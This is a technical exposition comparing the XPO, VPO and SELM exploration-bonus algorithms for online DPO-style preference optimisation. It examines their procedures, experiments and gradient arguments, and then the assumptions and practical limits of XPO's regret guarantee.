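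## How XPO, VPO and SELM run, step by step

XPO, VPO and SELM use nearly the same bonus but collect their comparisons differently. The difference matters because an optimistic estimate is useful only once an annotator compares the response it favours with another response that could show the estimate is wrong.

### XPO: a new response against a reference response

Xie and colleagues start with $\pi^{(1)}=\pi_{\rm ref}$ and an empty dataset. Round $t$ has four steps:

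1. Draw a prompt $x^{(t)}$. Sample one response from the current policy $\pi^{(t)}$ and a second, $\tilde y^{(t)}$, from $\pi_{\rm ref}$.
2. Ask an annotator which is better.
3. Add the comparison to all the earlier ones.
4. Compute the next policy as

$$\pi^{(t+1)}=\arg\min_{\pi}\Big\{\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y^{(i)}|x^{(i)})\Big\},$$

where the DPO loss is a sum over all $t$ comparisons. The reference policy never changes. After $T$ rounds the algorithm returns whichever of its policies has the highest value $J$, which developers can estimate on validation data.

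The reference response is the opponent in the comparison and also one of the responses whose log-probability the bonus lowers, so the bonus needs no extra sampling. The bonus and the preference loss each gain one term per round, so the balance between them stays the same throughout a run. Kumar and Becker's 1982 rule, by contrast, gave the data more weight over time. In XPO's theorem, $\alpha$ is smaller for longer planned runs, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

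With $\alpha=0$, XPO is online DPO except that the second response comes from $\pi_{\rm ref}$. Xie and colleagues say this small change is important because drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring enough when $\beta$ is small, even if $\pi_{\rm ref}$ covers the good responses well. They say this can be shown but don't give the proof. A small example makes the claim plausible.

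Suppose there are two responses, $a$ with reward 1 and $b$ with reward 0.5. The reference policy produces each half the time, and $\beta=0.05$. The algorithm must choose between two policies, one that is optimal if $a$ is better by 0.5 and one that is optimal if $b$ is better by 0.5. Because $\beta$ is so small, each policy produces its less favoured response only once in 22,000 samples. Suppose the first comparison is between $a$ and $b$, and $b$ wins, which happens 38 per cent of the time. The DPO loss then selects the policy that favours $b$.

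If both responses come from this policy, a pair contains an $a$ about once in 11,000 rounds. In all other rounds the annotator compares $b$ with $b$, and the DPO loss on such a pair is $\log 2$ for every policy. A bonus on reference responses doesn't help, because both policies give those responses the same average log-probability. A bonus on the current policy's own responses would eventually push the model from $b$ to $a$, but then both samples would be $a$, and the next update would push it back. The annotator would still almost never compare $a$ with $b$. Under XPO's rule, the second response differs from the first in half the rounds. After 100 rounds there are about 50 useful comparisons, and the chance that the record favours $a$ is about 95 per cent.

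Xie and colleagues' guarantee holds when the second response is sampled from any fixed distribution, not just $\pi_{\rm ref}$. They also describe a version that samples the second response from a randomly chosen earlier policy and computes the bonus on the responses that those earlier policies produced.

### VPO: two responses from the current policy

In the online algorithm of Cen, Mei and colleagues, both responses come from the current policy. An oracle (a person or a model) picks the better one, and the algorithm adds the comparison to its dataset. The next policy minimises the DPO loss plus $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm cal}}[\log\pi]$. The reference policy and the calibration distribution $\pi_{\rm cal}$ stay fixed, so a faithful implementation needs calibration responses from a source that training does not affect.

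Unlike XPO's bonus, VPO's also loses weight relative to the DPO loss over time, because the bonus is a single average with a constant $\alpha$ while the loss gains a term every round. The regret theorem sets $\alpha$ roughly proportional to $\sqrt T$, so the bonus's weight per comparison is about $\sqrt T/t$ in round $t$, ignoring constants. It starts high and falls to about $1/\sqrt T$ in the last round, which is roughly the weight XPO uses throughout.

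VPO uses the kind of pairs that Xie and colleagues warn against, but its theorem doesn't contradict their warning. The regret bound contains the factor $\exp(C/\beta)$, where $C$ limits the size of the reward parameters. With $C=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, this factor is nearly 500 million, so a policy could stay stuck on $b$ for a long time without violating the bound.

### SELM: a new response against two old ones

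Zhang and colleagues don't start from an empty dataset. They use UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response sampled from various language models. They split the dataset into three equal parts and use one part per round:

1. For each prompt in the new part, sample one response $y$ from the latest model.
2. Rank $y$ together with the two responses already in the dataset. The best of the three becomes the preferred response and the worst becomes the rejected one.
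3. Minimise the DPO loss on this part plus $\alpha$ times the average of $\log\pi(y|x)$ over the new responses.
4. Make the trained model the new reference policy.

The ranking comes from PairRM, a model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also tried comparing $y$ with the preferred response alone and using the result to decide which of the pair $y$ should replace, but this worked less well when they tuned their DPO baseline.

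If the new response $y$ comes second in the ranking, it drops out of the comparison and the DPO loss uses the original pair. The bonus still lowers the log-probability of $y$, and is the only term that acts on $y$ directly.

Each round trains only on its own comparisons, so whatever the model learned from earlier ones remains only in its weights. This departs from the principle behind the bonus, which relies on accumulated evidence to constrain the estimates. The model also never gets a second try at the same prompt, so an unusually good response found in the first round helps later rounds only through generalisation to other prompts.

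When the reference is reset after each round, the $\beta$ penalty limits each step, but the total distance from the starting model can keep growing. In the closed-form solution, a round that fits reward $r$ multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalises. Three rounds that fit the same $r$ therefore give a policy proportional to $\pi_0\exp(3r/\beta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. One round with a third of the $\beta$ would give the same policy.

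Resetting the reference also changes which responses the bonus makes less likely. A good response that becomes common in round one is a reference response in round two, so the bonus then lowers its probability. Each round usually starts training from the new reference, where the expected gradient of the bonus is zero.

The table compares the procedures as their authors wrote them down.

| | XPO | VPO | SELM |
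|---|---|---|---|
| New response from | current policy | current policy | latest model |
| Compared with | a response from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ | another response from the current policy | the two responses in the dataset |
| Annotator | any person or model | any person or model | a ranking model |
| Comparisons in the loss | all so far | all so far | the current third of the dataset |
| Bonus on | the $\pi_{\rm ref}$ responses in the pairs | responses from a fixed $\pi_{\rm cal}$ | the new response |
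| Reference policy | fixed | fixed | reset after every round |

### SELM's argument from the gradient

Zhang and colleagues claim that their bonus corrects a fault in DPO, which they call indiscriminate favouring of unseen responses. Their starting point is an identity. Averaged over responses from the reference policy, the implicit reward $\hat r$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big).$$

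This is zero when training starts and negative as soon as $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\rm ref}$. Reference responses therefore lose log-probability on average, and other responses gain what they lose. Zhang and colleagues say that DPO does this without distinguishing good unseen responses from bad ones, and that their bonus adds the missing selectivity. They support this with the gradient of the bonus term:

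$$\nabla\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}[\log\pi(y|x)]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\exp\big(-\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\Big].$$

To get this, they replace the average over $\pi_{\rm ref}$ with an average over $\pi$ and correct for the change by weighting each response by $\pi_{\rm ref}/\pi$. By the definition of the implicit reward, that ratio is $\exp(-\hat r/\beta)$. For example, a response that the model now produces half as often as the reference policy did has weight 2. Since training minimises the term, it seems to push down hardest on responses with low implicit reward.

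But the weights only undo the change of sampling distribution. The response with weight 1/2 is also sampled twice as often from $\pi$ as from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, so its total contribution is still $\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)$. The formula rewrites the same gradient, so it can't add selectivity. Their Theorem 5.1, on the policy that minimises the implicit reward, has the same weakness, since that policy is $\pi_{\rm ref}$.

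The diagnosis also has a problem, because the identity holds for every policy, including the optimal one, so a falling average on reference responses isn't a fault in itself. The bonus lowers this average further by increasing the KL divergence on the identity's right-hand side. Whether that helps depends on how well DPO has generalised to the unseen responses, which can be learned only from the next round of comparisons.

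Zhang and colleagues also report that, after round one, SELM assigned higher implicit reward than the DPO model to both the preferred and the rejected responses in held-out data. An increase for both doesn't show that SELM distinguishes good responses from bad ones. After round two, they sampled three responses per prompt from each model, and SELM's had the higher average implicit reward on most prompts. If they scored each model's responses with that model's own implicit reward, this average estimates $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})$. A higher value then means that SELM had moved further from its reference, which is little evidence that it moved towards better responses.

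### What the XPO experiment ran

The analysed version of XPO makes one comparison per round and minimises its objective exactly. For the experiment, Xie and colleagues adapted an existing three-round pipeline for iterative DPO. Each round used 20,000 prompts, and a preference model with 8 billion parameters labelled the responses. The pipeline normally samples eight responses per prompt and pairs the best with the worst, which is a crude way of exploring, but the XPO run sampled only two. The reference model in every round was a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

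According to Xie and colleagues, the guarantee still holds with fewer rounds and larger batches. Cen and colleagues note that $M$ comparisons per round improve VPO's regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt M$. But a larger batch mostly gives a more precise measurement of what the current policy already produces. A corrected estimate can affect the policy's responses only in the next round, and three rounds leave few chances for that.

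The appendix on implementation reveals a larger difference. In the experiment both responses came from the current policy, which is the choice that the paper's main text advises against. The bonus covered the preference data themselves, including the preferred responses. (Li and colleagues describe XPO's implemented bonus as an average over reference responses, which fits the pseudocode better than the experiment.)

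The schedule for $\alpha$ makes this difference less important, because only round two combines a bonus with pairs that differ from those the theory prescribes. The value of $\alpha$ is $10^{-5}$ in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. In round one, the current policy is the reference policy, so the pairs match the theory. Round three is plain DPO, which is reasonable because nobody collects comparisons after the final update, so further exploration would be wasted.

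These values of $\alpha$ are also very small. As the objective is written, the DPO loss has a gradient of size $\beta\sigma(-m)$ with respect to the log-probability of each compared response, where $m$ is the preferred response's lead in implicit reward. With $\beta=0.1$, this is 0.05 at the start of training, when $m=0$. The bonus has a gradient of size $10^{-5}$, 5,000 times smaller. The two become equal only when the model gives the preferred response a 99.99 per cent chance of winning. The DPO loss doesn't act directly on responses outside the data, but it changes the weights that all responses share, and this probably changes the probabilities of unseen responses more than the bonus does.

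For stability, Xie and colleagues clipped $\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ in the bonus to between −500 and 500, citing their theorem's assumption that this quantity is bounded. With $\beta=0.1$, that allows implicit rewards between −50 and 50. If one response's implicit reward is 5 higher than another's, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of being preferred, so the clipping keeps the bonus from growing without limit but otherwise hardly restricts the policy.

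### What the VPO experiments ran

Cen and colleagues ran two online experiments with language models. In the first, a small PaLM 2 model learned to summarise posts over 5,000 training steps while a larger PaLM 2 model labelled its responses. A buffer stored the labelled comparisons and supplied the responses used in the bonus. Of the three papers' language-model experiments, this one comes closest to the many small rounds in the theory.

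The VPO experiments used $\alpha=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, and divided the weight by $\sqrt{1+\text{steps}}$ during training. The paper calls this decrease exponential, but it is much slower. By the last step, the weight had fallen by a factor of about 71. This decay serves the same purpose as the growing sum in the analysed algorithm. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, VPO's formula gives the bonus an initial strength of 0.01 on each response it applies to, which is a fifth of DPO's initial strength and 1,000 times XPO's setting.

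The second experiment used SELM's set-up. Cen and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into four parts, trained a plain DPO model on the first and ran one round of VPO on each of the others, with PairRM as the annotator. They tried two ways of forming pairs: ranking one new response against two old ones, as SELM does, and comparing two new responses with each other. Only the second matches their algorithm. The published scores are from the better of the two checkpoints.

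Both experiments used rejected responses as a stand-in for $\pi_{\rm cal}$. This moves the reward's zero point from round to round and also changes which responses the bonus favours. Suppose a policy produces A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by 1. B loses 73 per cent of its comparisons with A, but it makes up only about 62 per cent of the rejected responses because pairs of two As or two Bs also have a loser. With one adjustable score per response, the push on A's score is the policy's probability of A minus A's share of the rejected responses, or $0.50-0.38=0.12$. The bonus therefore raises A, which the comparisons had already shown to be better.

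So part of VPO's bonus, as implemented, repeats the preference signal. The substitution is still useful in practice because the bonus never acts directly against a preferred response. For this reason, Li and colleagues compute their own bonus only on rejected responses.

### What SELM's proof covers

Zhang and colleagues say that the algorithm they analyse differs from the one they ran. The analysed version, which resembles XPO, starts with an empty dataset, pairs a response from the latest policy with one from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, keeps every comparison and averages the bonus over $\pi_{\rm ref}$.

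Its pseudocode also replaces $\pi_{\rm ref}$ with the latest policy at the end of each round. Taken literally, this step makes both responses in the next pair come from the same policy, which removes XPO's safeguard. But the regret proof keeps $\pi_{\rm ref}$ fixed in both the objective and the sampling, so it applies to a version without resets.

The experiments did reset the reference. They also discarded old comparisons and ranked new responses against other models' answers. The 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model went through a round of plain DPO before SELM, while Llama 3 started directly with SELM. Zhang and colleagues tuned the batch size, learning rate and number of rounds for iterative DPO and reused them for SELM. They then tried four values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 0.005 and kept the one with the highest average score from an external reward model on held-out prompts, which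 was 0.001 for Zephyr and 0.0001 for Llama 3. They did not use the theorem's formula to choose $\alpha$.

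## How XPO's guarantee is proved and what it assumes

XPO's guarantee puts an upper bound on the number of comparisons the algorithm needs, even when the reference policy almost never produces the best responses. Each step of the proof relies on an assumption, so going through the steps shows what would go wrong if one of these assumptions failed for a language model.

### The theorem

Xie and colleagues analyse the version of XPO that pairs each new response with one from $\pi_{\rm ref}$. They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best policy $\hat\pi$ among those computed in $T$ rounds satisfies

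$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\rm cov}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The symbols mean the following:

- $J$ is the average true reward minus the KL penalty, and $\pi^\star$ is the policy that maximises it. The left-hand side is therefore the shortfall of $\hat\pi$.
- $T$ is the number of rounds, with one comparison in each.
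- $\Pi$ is the policy class, the set of policies that training can choose from, and $|\Pi|$ is its size. For a language model, it contains one policy for every setting of the weights.
- $R_{\max}$ is the top of the reward scale, which starts at 0.
- $V_{\max}$ limits how far any policy in the class can be from $\pi_{\rm ref}$: for every response, $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})|\le V_{\max}/\beta$.
- $C_{\rm cov}(\Pi)$ is the coverability of the class, which measures how well the best single distribution could cover every policy in it.

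Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ arises because large reward gaps are hard to learn from win-or-lose labels. More importantly, $1/\beta$ does not appear in an exponent, whereas online DPO can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$.

The bound describes how the number of comparisons needed scales, but the numbers it gives for a real model are useless. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 89 billion. If $R_{\max}=V_{\max}=1$ and $C_{\rm cov}=2$, which is very generous, and we ignore the constant and the remaining logarithms, a shortfall of 0.1 requires about $4\times10^{15}$ comparisons, while the XPO experiment used 60,000 prompts. Counting every setting of the weights surely exaggerates the effective size of the policy class, but nobody knows by how much.

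### Log-ratios, Q-values and deterministic text

The proof starts from the identity behind XPO's bonus. For the optimal policy and every response,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} = r(x,y)-V^\star(x),$$

where $V^\star(x)$ depends only on the prompt. If a response is a single choice, this is just the closed form with $V^\star=\beta\log Z$. Xie and colleagues derive it one token at a time, which leads them to interpret DPO as a method for learning Q-values.

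In reinforcement learning, $Q^\star(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Here the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and values are net of the KL penalty. The value of a state is $V^\star(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\rm ref}(a|s)\,e^{Q^\star(s,a)/\beta}$. For each token, the optimal policy's scaled log-ratio is $Q^\star(s,a)-V^\star(s)$.

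Appending a given token always leads to the same next state $s'$, so $Q^\star(s,a)$ equals the token's reward plus $V^\star(s')$. When we add up the log-ratios over a response, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. For example, suppose the prompt has value 0.4, the value is 0.7 after one token and 0.6 after two, and the third token completes a response with reward 0.9. The three scaled log-ratios are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3, which sum to 0.5, or 0.9 minus 0.4.

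An imperfect policy corresponds to some other function $f$ in place of $Q^\star$. The policy's log-ratio contains an extra term, the sum of the Bellman errors of $f$. A Bellman error is the difference between $f(s,a)$ and the sum of the token's reward and the next state's value under $f$. $Q^\star$ has no such errors. DPO fits differences in log-ratio to differences in reward, so it pushes the summed errors of the two responses in each comparison towards equality. Xie and colleagues call this implicit $Q^\star$-approximation. It extends a token-level observation about DPO that Rafailov's group had published a month earlier.

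The cancellation fails if the next state is random. Suppose a model writes a search query, the search engine returns a useful page half the time, and the reward is 1 for a useful page and 0 otherwise. The model wrote the same tokens in both cases, so the log-ratio is the same. But the rewards differ by 1, so no policy can satisfy the identity for both outcomes. Xie and colleagues therefore limit their theorem to deterministic transitions and doubt that the unmodified DPO objective suits random ones. Transitions are deterministic in ordinary text generation, but often not when an agent uses tools or talks to a user.

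For text, the token-level view gives no better bound than treating each response as one choice. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi note in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) that the two problems are statistically equivalent when transitions are known and deterministic, as they are in text. (Dylan Foster is also an author of XPO.) The token-level view matters for other deterministic environments because the theorem does not require the algorithm to know the transitions in advance.

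### Splitting the regret

As in the derivation of VPO's bonus, the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi^\star/\pi_{\rm ref})$ is $J(\pi^\star)$ under any distribution of responses. Xie and colleagues take it under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, subtract $J(\pi)$, and add and subtract one term to get

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[\beta\log\pi-\beta\log\pi^\star\big]}_{\text{optimism part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\beta\log\tfrac{\pi}{\pi_{\rm ref}}-r\Big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\Big[\beta\log\tfrac{\pi}{\pi_{\rm ref}}-r\Big]}_{\text{reward-error part}}.$$

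The optimism part is the true best value minus the best value that $\pi$ implies, so it is positive when the implied value is too low and negative when it is too high. The reward-error part measures how much more $\pi$'s implied rewards overestimate the true rewards for its own responses than for reference responses.

The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows how the two parts behave. The reference policy produces C once in 1,000 samples, and $\beta$ is 0.1. In the left column of the table, C's true reward is 1.5 but the policy implies a reward of 0. The right column swaps these two values.

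| | Too pessimistic about C | Too hopeful about C |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing C | 0.00001 | 0.98 |
| Optimism part | 0.379 | −0.379 |
| Reward-error part | 0.001 | 1.465 |
| Regret in one round | 0.380 | 1.086 |

The hopeful policy loses almost three times as much in that round, but its loss comes from reward error, which annotators soon correct. The pessimistic policy has almost no reward error to correct. The algorithm therefore has to keep the optimism part from being positive, and the bonus does this.

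### How the bonus controls the optimism part

XPO's policy $\pi_t$ minimises, over all of $\Pi$, the DPO loss plus a bonus term that increases with the policy's log-probability on reference responses. If $\pi^\star$ is in $\Pi$, the objective at $\pi_t$ is no higher than at $\pi^\star$. So $\pi_t$ can have a higher log-probability on reference responses than $\pi^\star$ only if it fits the recorded comparisons better.

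There is little room for that. The annotators' labels follow the rewards that $\pi^\star$ encodes, so another policy can fit better only by luck. A standard likelihood argument limits this luck to about $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ over the whole record, and a policy whose predicted win probabilities are wrong on past pairs has less room still. After $n$ comparisons, the result is roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\times(\text{optimism part})+\kappa\times(\text{mean squared reward error on past pairs})\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{n}.$$

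There is also a smaller term for the randomness of the sampled reference responses. The constant $\kappa = 1/\big(8(R_{\max}+V_{\max})e^{2R_{\max}}\big)^2$ converts errors in win probabilities into errors in reward differences.

The inequality limits pessimism because the optimism part can exceed zero by at most about $\beta\log|\Pi|/(\alpha n)$, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate. It also limits unfounded optimism, because the squared error on past pairs can be large only if the optimism part is sufficiently negative. The proof must still show that accuracy on past pairs eventually leads to accuracy on the current policy's responses.

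### From past responses to current ones

A policy could predict every earlier comparison correctly and then put all its probability on a response that earlier policies never produced. This can happen repeatedly, but coverability limits how often. By definition,

$$C_{\rm cov}(\Pi)=\inf_{\mu}\;\sup_{x,y}\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

In other words, some distribution $\mu$ gives every response at least $1/C_{\rm cov}$ of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. (The full definition weights prompts by how often they occur.) $\mu$ appears only in the proof, so the algorithm never has to find it or sample from it.

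Xie and colleagues treat a response $y$ as new until the probabilities that successive policies have given it add up to $C_{\rm cov}\,\mu(y)$. No single policy can give $y$ more than this amount, so its total probability while new is at most $2C_{\rm cov}\,\mu(y)$. Summing over all responses gives a bound of $2C_{\rm cov}$. If $C_{\rm cov}$ is 2, new responses account for at most four rounds' worth of sampling, however many rounds the run lasts.

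Once a response is no longer new, earlier policies have sampled it often enough for the past data to be informative. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the current error by the past squared error times the ratio of the response's current probability to its accumulated probability. These ratios shrink as probability accumulates, much like the terms of $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, so their sum over $T$ rounds grows only logarithmically, on the order of $C_{\rm cov}\log T$.

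This step also shows why the second response should come from a fixed distribution. If it always comes from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, its probability cancels and the ratio depends only on the first response. Otherwise, the general form of the proof requires accuracy on pairs with one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy. If both responses in each recorded pair came from the same policy, the record may contain no such pairs, as in the earlier two-response example.

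Putting the two parts together, and leaving out logarithms and a term that does not depend on $\alpha$, the average regret per round is at most about

$$\frac{\alpha\,C_{\rm cov}}{\beta\kappa}+\frac{\beta\log|\Pi|}{\alpha T}.$$

The first term grows with $\alpha$ because a stronger bonus lets the policy contradict more of the data, while the second shrinks because a stronger bonus allows less pessimism. The best $\alpha$ makes the two terms equal, which gives the square root in the theorem. The bound also holds for $\hat\pi$ because the best round is at least as good as the average one.

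### Can a network represent the optimal policy?

The proof compares every $\pi_t$ with $\pi^\star$, so $\pi^\star$ must be in $\Pi$. Xie and colleagues call this assumption, policy realizability, minimal for sample-efficient reinforcement learning. It is standard in the theory but can be very demanding for a language model.

This is because the optimal policy's probabilities for the first token depend on every way $\pi_{\rm ref}$ might finish the response. For example, a prompt might ask for a prime factor of a 40-digit number that is the product of two 20-digit primes, and allow the response to contain only the factor. The reference policy guesses digits at random. A correct factor has reward 1, anything else has reward 0, and an annotator can check the answer by division. At $\beta=0.02$, the optimal policy gives a correct factor about 99 per cent of the time. A network representing this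 policy would have to factor the number before writing its first digit. The usual argument for exploring with feedback is that checking an answer may be much easier than finding one, but the assumption requires the class to contain a policy that already finds the answer.

Foster and colleagues prove that a related failure can occur in a much simpler policy class. Policies in this class choose each token with a softmax over linear scores, as a language model does if training changes only its last layer. Even when the reward is linear in the same features, the class may not contain the optimal policy $\pi^\star$, because the $Q^\star$-values that determine the optimal next token need not be linear. The XPO theorem has no error term for a class that contains a policy close to $\pi^\star$ but not $\pi^\star$ itself.

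A larger network makes realizability more plausible, but it also increases $\log|\Pi|$ and usually $C_{\rm cov}$.

### Bounded density ratios

The limit $V_{\max}$ on log-ratios keeps the bonus on sampled reference responses close to its expected value and caps the damage a reward error can do while a response is still new. Xie and colleagues describe $V_{\max}$ as measurable and controllable in practice, and expect it to be no larger than about $R_{\max}$ for log-linear policies.

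Developers can measure log-ratios on the responses they sample, but the assumption covers every possible response under every policy in the class. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so if training can change each token's log-probability by up to 1, a 500-token response can have a log-ratio of 500. At $\beta=0.1$, this makes $V_{\max}$ 50. The clipping range in the XPO experiment corresponds to the same value. With $R_{\max}=1$, raising $V_{\max}$ from 1 to 50 multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by about 650.

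### Who decides what is good

The reward $r$ in the theorem is whatever reward makes the Bradley–Terry model match the annotator's choices. If the annotator is a preference model that favours long answers, then $\pi^\star$ produces long answers, and the theorem guarantees that XPO will learn to produce them efficiently. More comparisons cannot correct this bias, since the same annotator labels them.

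Errors in the preference model matter more for an exploring algorithm than for a passive one. The bonus encourages responses unlike those of the reference policy, and a preference model trained on ordinary responses is probably least reliable on these. If it overrates a strange response, XPO will treat that response as a real improvement.

Some patterns of preference cannot be represented by any reward function. If annotators usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the rewards would have to satisfy $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible. The theorem does not apply in such cases, and Xie and colleagues leave general preference models to future work.

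### How large is coverability?

The definition of $C_{\rm cov}$ has a simple solution. The best $\mu$ gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy in the class gives it, and so

$$C_{\rm cov}(\Pi)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_y\,\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\pi(y|x)\Big].$$

With two possible responses, the sum has two terms and neither exceeds 1, so $C_{\rm cov}$ is at most 2. A distribution that picks each response half the time achieves this bound for any policy class and any $\beta$.

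Coverage by $\pi_{\rm ref}$ can be far worse. In Xie and colleagues' example of how passive exploration can fail, response $a$ has reward 1 and response $b$ has reward 0.5, and the reference policy may produce $a$ with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. For small $\beta$, the optimal policy still produces $a$ almost always, because the reward gap outweighs the penalty. The ratio $\pi^\star(a)/\pi_{\rm ref}(a)$ is then about $e^{1/(8\beta)}$, or roughly 270,000 at $\beta=0.01$ and 72 billion at $\beta=0.005$. XPO's theorem depends on the 2 and not on these ratios, which is its main advantage over guarantees for passive methods.

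But language models have far more than two possible responses. If training could make a network produce any one of $N$ responses at least half the time, then $C_{\rm cov}$ would be at least $N/2$. Large networks can memorise arbitrary text, so $N$ could be enormous. The limit on log-ratios implies that $C_{\rm cov}\le e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$. With $V_{\max}=1$, this upper bound is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ but $3\times10^{43}$ at $\beta=0.01$. If $C_{\rm cov}$ were near the bound, the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ would return. Xie and colleagues expect it to be much smaller when the policies in the class are strongly correlated or quite random, but whether fine-tuned language models fit that description has to be tested empirically.

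Coverability also counts every wording as a separate response. If one policy writes "the answer is 12" and another writes "12 is the answer", the sum includes both, although an annotator who judges one knows nearly everything about the other. A more general version of the theorem addresses this by replacing $C_{\rm cov}$ with the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which measures how often a policy can make a large error on its current responses after only small errors on past ones. When rewards are linear in $d$ known features, this coefficient is at most of order $d$, however many responses there are, and the number of comparisons grows like $d^2$. With 4,000 features, $R_{\max}=1$ and a target shortfall of 0.1, that is still about 90 billion comparisons, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

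Nobody seems to have published an estimate of $C_{\rm cov}$ for a real language model. One could estimate a lower bound by taking $K$ fine-tuned versions of a model, sampling responses equally from each, and averaging the ratio of the highest probability any version gives a response to the mean probability across versions. This average is between 1 and $K$, and the coverability of the whole class is at least that large. However, small differences at each token add up over a long response, so even similar models would probably give an average close to $K$. An upper bound is harder to find because it must also hold for policies that nobody has trained.

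Researchers have instead studied how well the starting model covers good responses. Foster and colleagues cite several groups who found that existing pre-trained models have favourable coverage on tasks of interest. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) partly explains this by proving that next-token prediction can give a model good coverage of its training distribution even when its cross-entropy loss is too high to be informative. Neither result establishes the size of $C_{\rm cov}$, which depends on every policy in the class, not just the good ones. If base models cover good responses well, the case for the bonus is weaker, because ordinary sampling will also find those responses.

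### Choosing the weight of the bonus

The theorem sets

$$\alpha=c\cdot\frac{\beta}{(V_{\max}+R_{\max})e^{2R_{\max}}}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T\,C_{\rm cov}(\Pi)}},$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. Developers choose $\beta$ and $T$ themselves but do not know most of the other quantities. With $c=1$, $\beta=0.1$, $R_{\max}=V_{\max}=1$, $C_{\rm cov}=2$ and $T=60{,}000$, the formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 6 if $\Pi$ contains every setting of 8 billion 16-bit weights. If $\Pi$ contains only a million policies and $\delta=0.05$, it gives about 0.0001. The experiment started at 0.00001.

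If $\alpha$ is too large or too small by a factor of 10, one of the two terms in the regret bound becomes 10 times larger and the other 10 times smaller, so their sum is only about five times as large. But the two values above differ by a factor of more than 50,000. In practice, $\alpha$ has to be tuned by experiment, and the tuned value has no particular connection to the theorem.

### Minimising exactly

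The proof uses exact minimisation only to ensure that the objective at $\pi_t$ is no higher than at $\pi^\star$. Training could therefore stop short of the global minimum, provided that it meets this condition.

It has to meet this condition very closely, though. Suppose the objective at $\pi_t$ is higher than at $\pi^\star$ by $g$ per comparison. Repeating the argument with this gap adds $(\beta/\alpha)\,g$ to the regret bound. With the experiment's initial values of $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=10^{-5}$, $\beta/\alpha$ is 10,000, so a gap of 0.001, in a loss that starts at 0.69 per comparison, would add 10 to the bound. That would make the guarantee worthless on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can check for such a gap, because that would require knowing $\pi^\star$.

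Gradient descent may well leave such a gap, because the bonus makes the objective non-convex. Xie and colleagues note that the objective becomes convex when $\beta$ is large compared with $R_{\max}$, but the optimal policy then stays close to $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and there is little need for deliberate exploration. Foster and colleagues write that no polynomial-time method is known for minimising XPO's objective, even for linear softmax policies with a small set of responses.

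They also tried to prove that none exists. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, assuming the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm that collects all its data by sampling from policies in the class can be efficient in both data and computation. This includes every method that only changes the DPO loss. Under this hypothesis, even randomized algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 by publishing a deterministic algorithm that solves 3-SAT in subexponential time. Cook (2026) reported the refutation the next day in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis therefore rests on a false premise, including one in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which Xie and colleagues had cited as evidence that optimism is intractable in general.

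None of this gives developers a way to minimise the XPO objective. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm is equivalent to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. It is again an open question whether an efficient method exists.

Another result by Foster and colleagues does not use the hypothesis. It covers algorithms that learn about a response only by sampling it. For some problems with enough features, such an algorithm must draw a number of samples at least of the order of the largest ratio $\pi^\star(y|x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)$, or $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ if that is smaller, unless it requests rewards for at least an eighth as many responses as exist. In the problem they construct, one hidden response has a high reward. An algorithm can either search through exponentially many parameter settings for one that produces this response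 or keep sampling from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ until the response appears.

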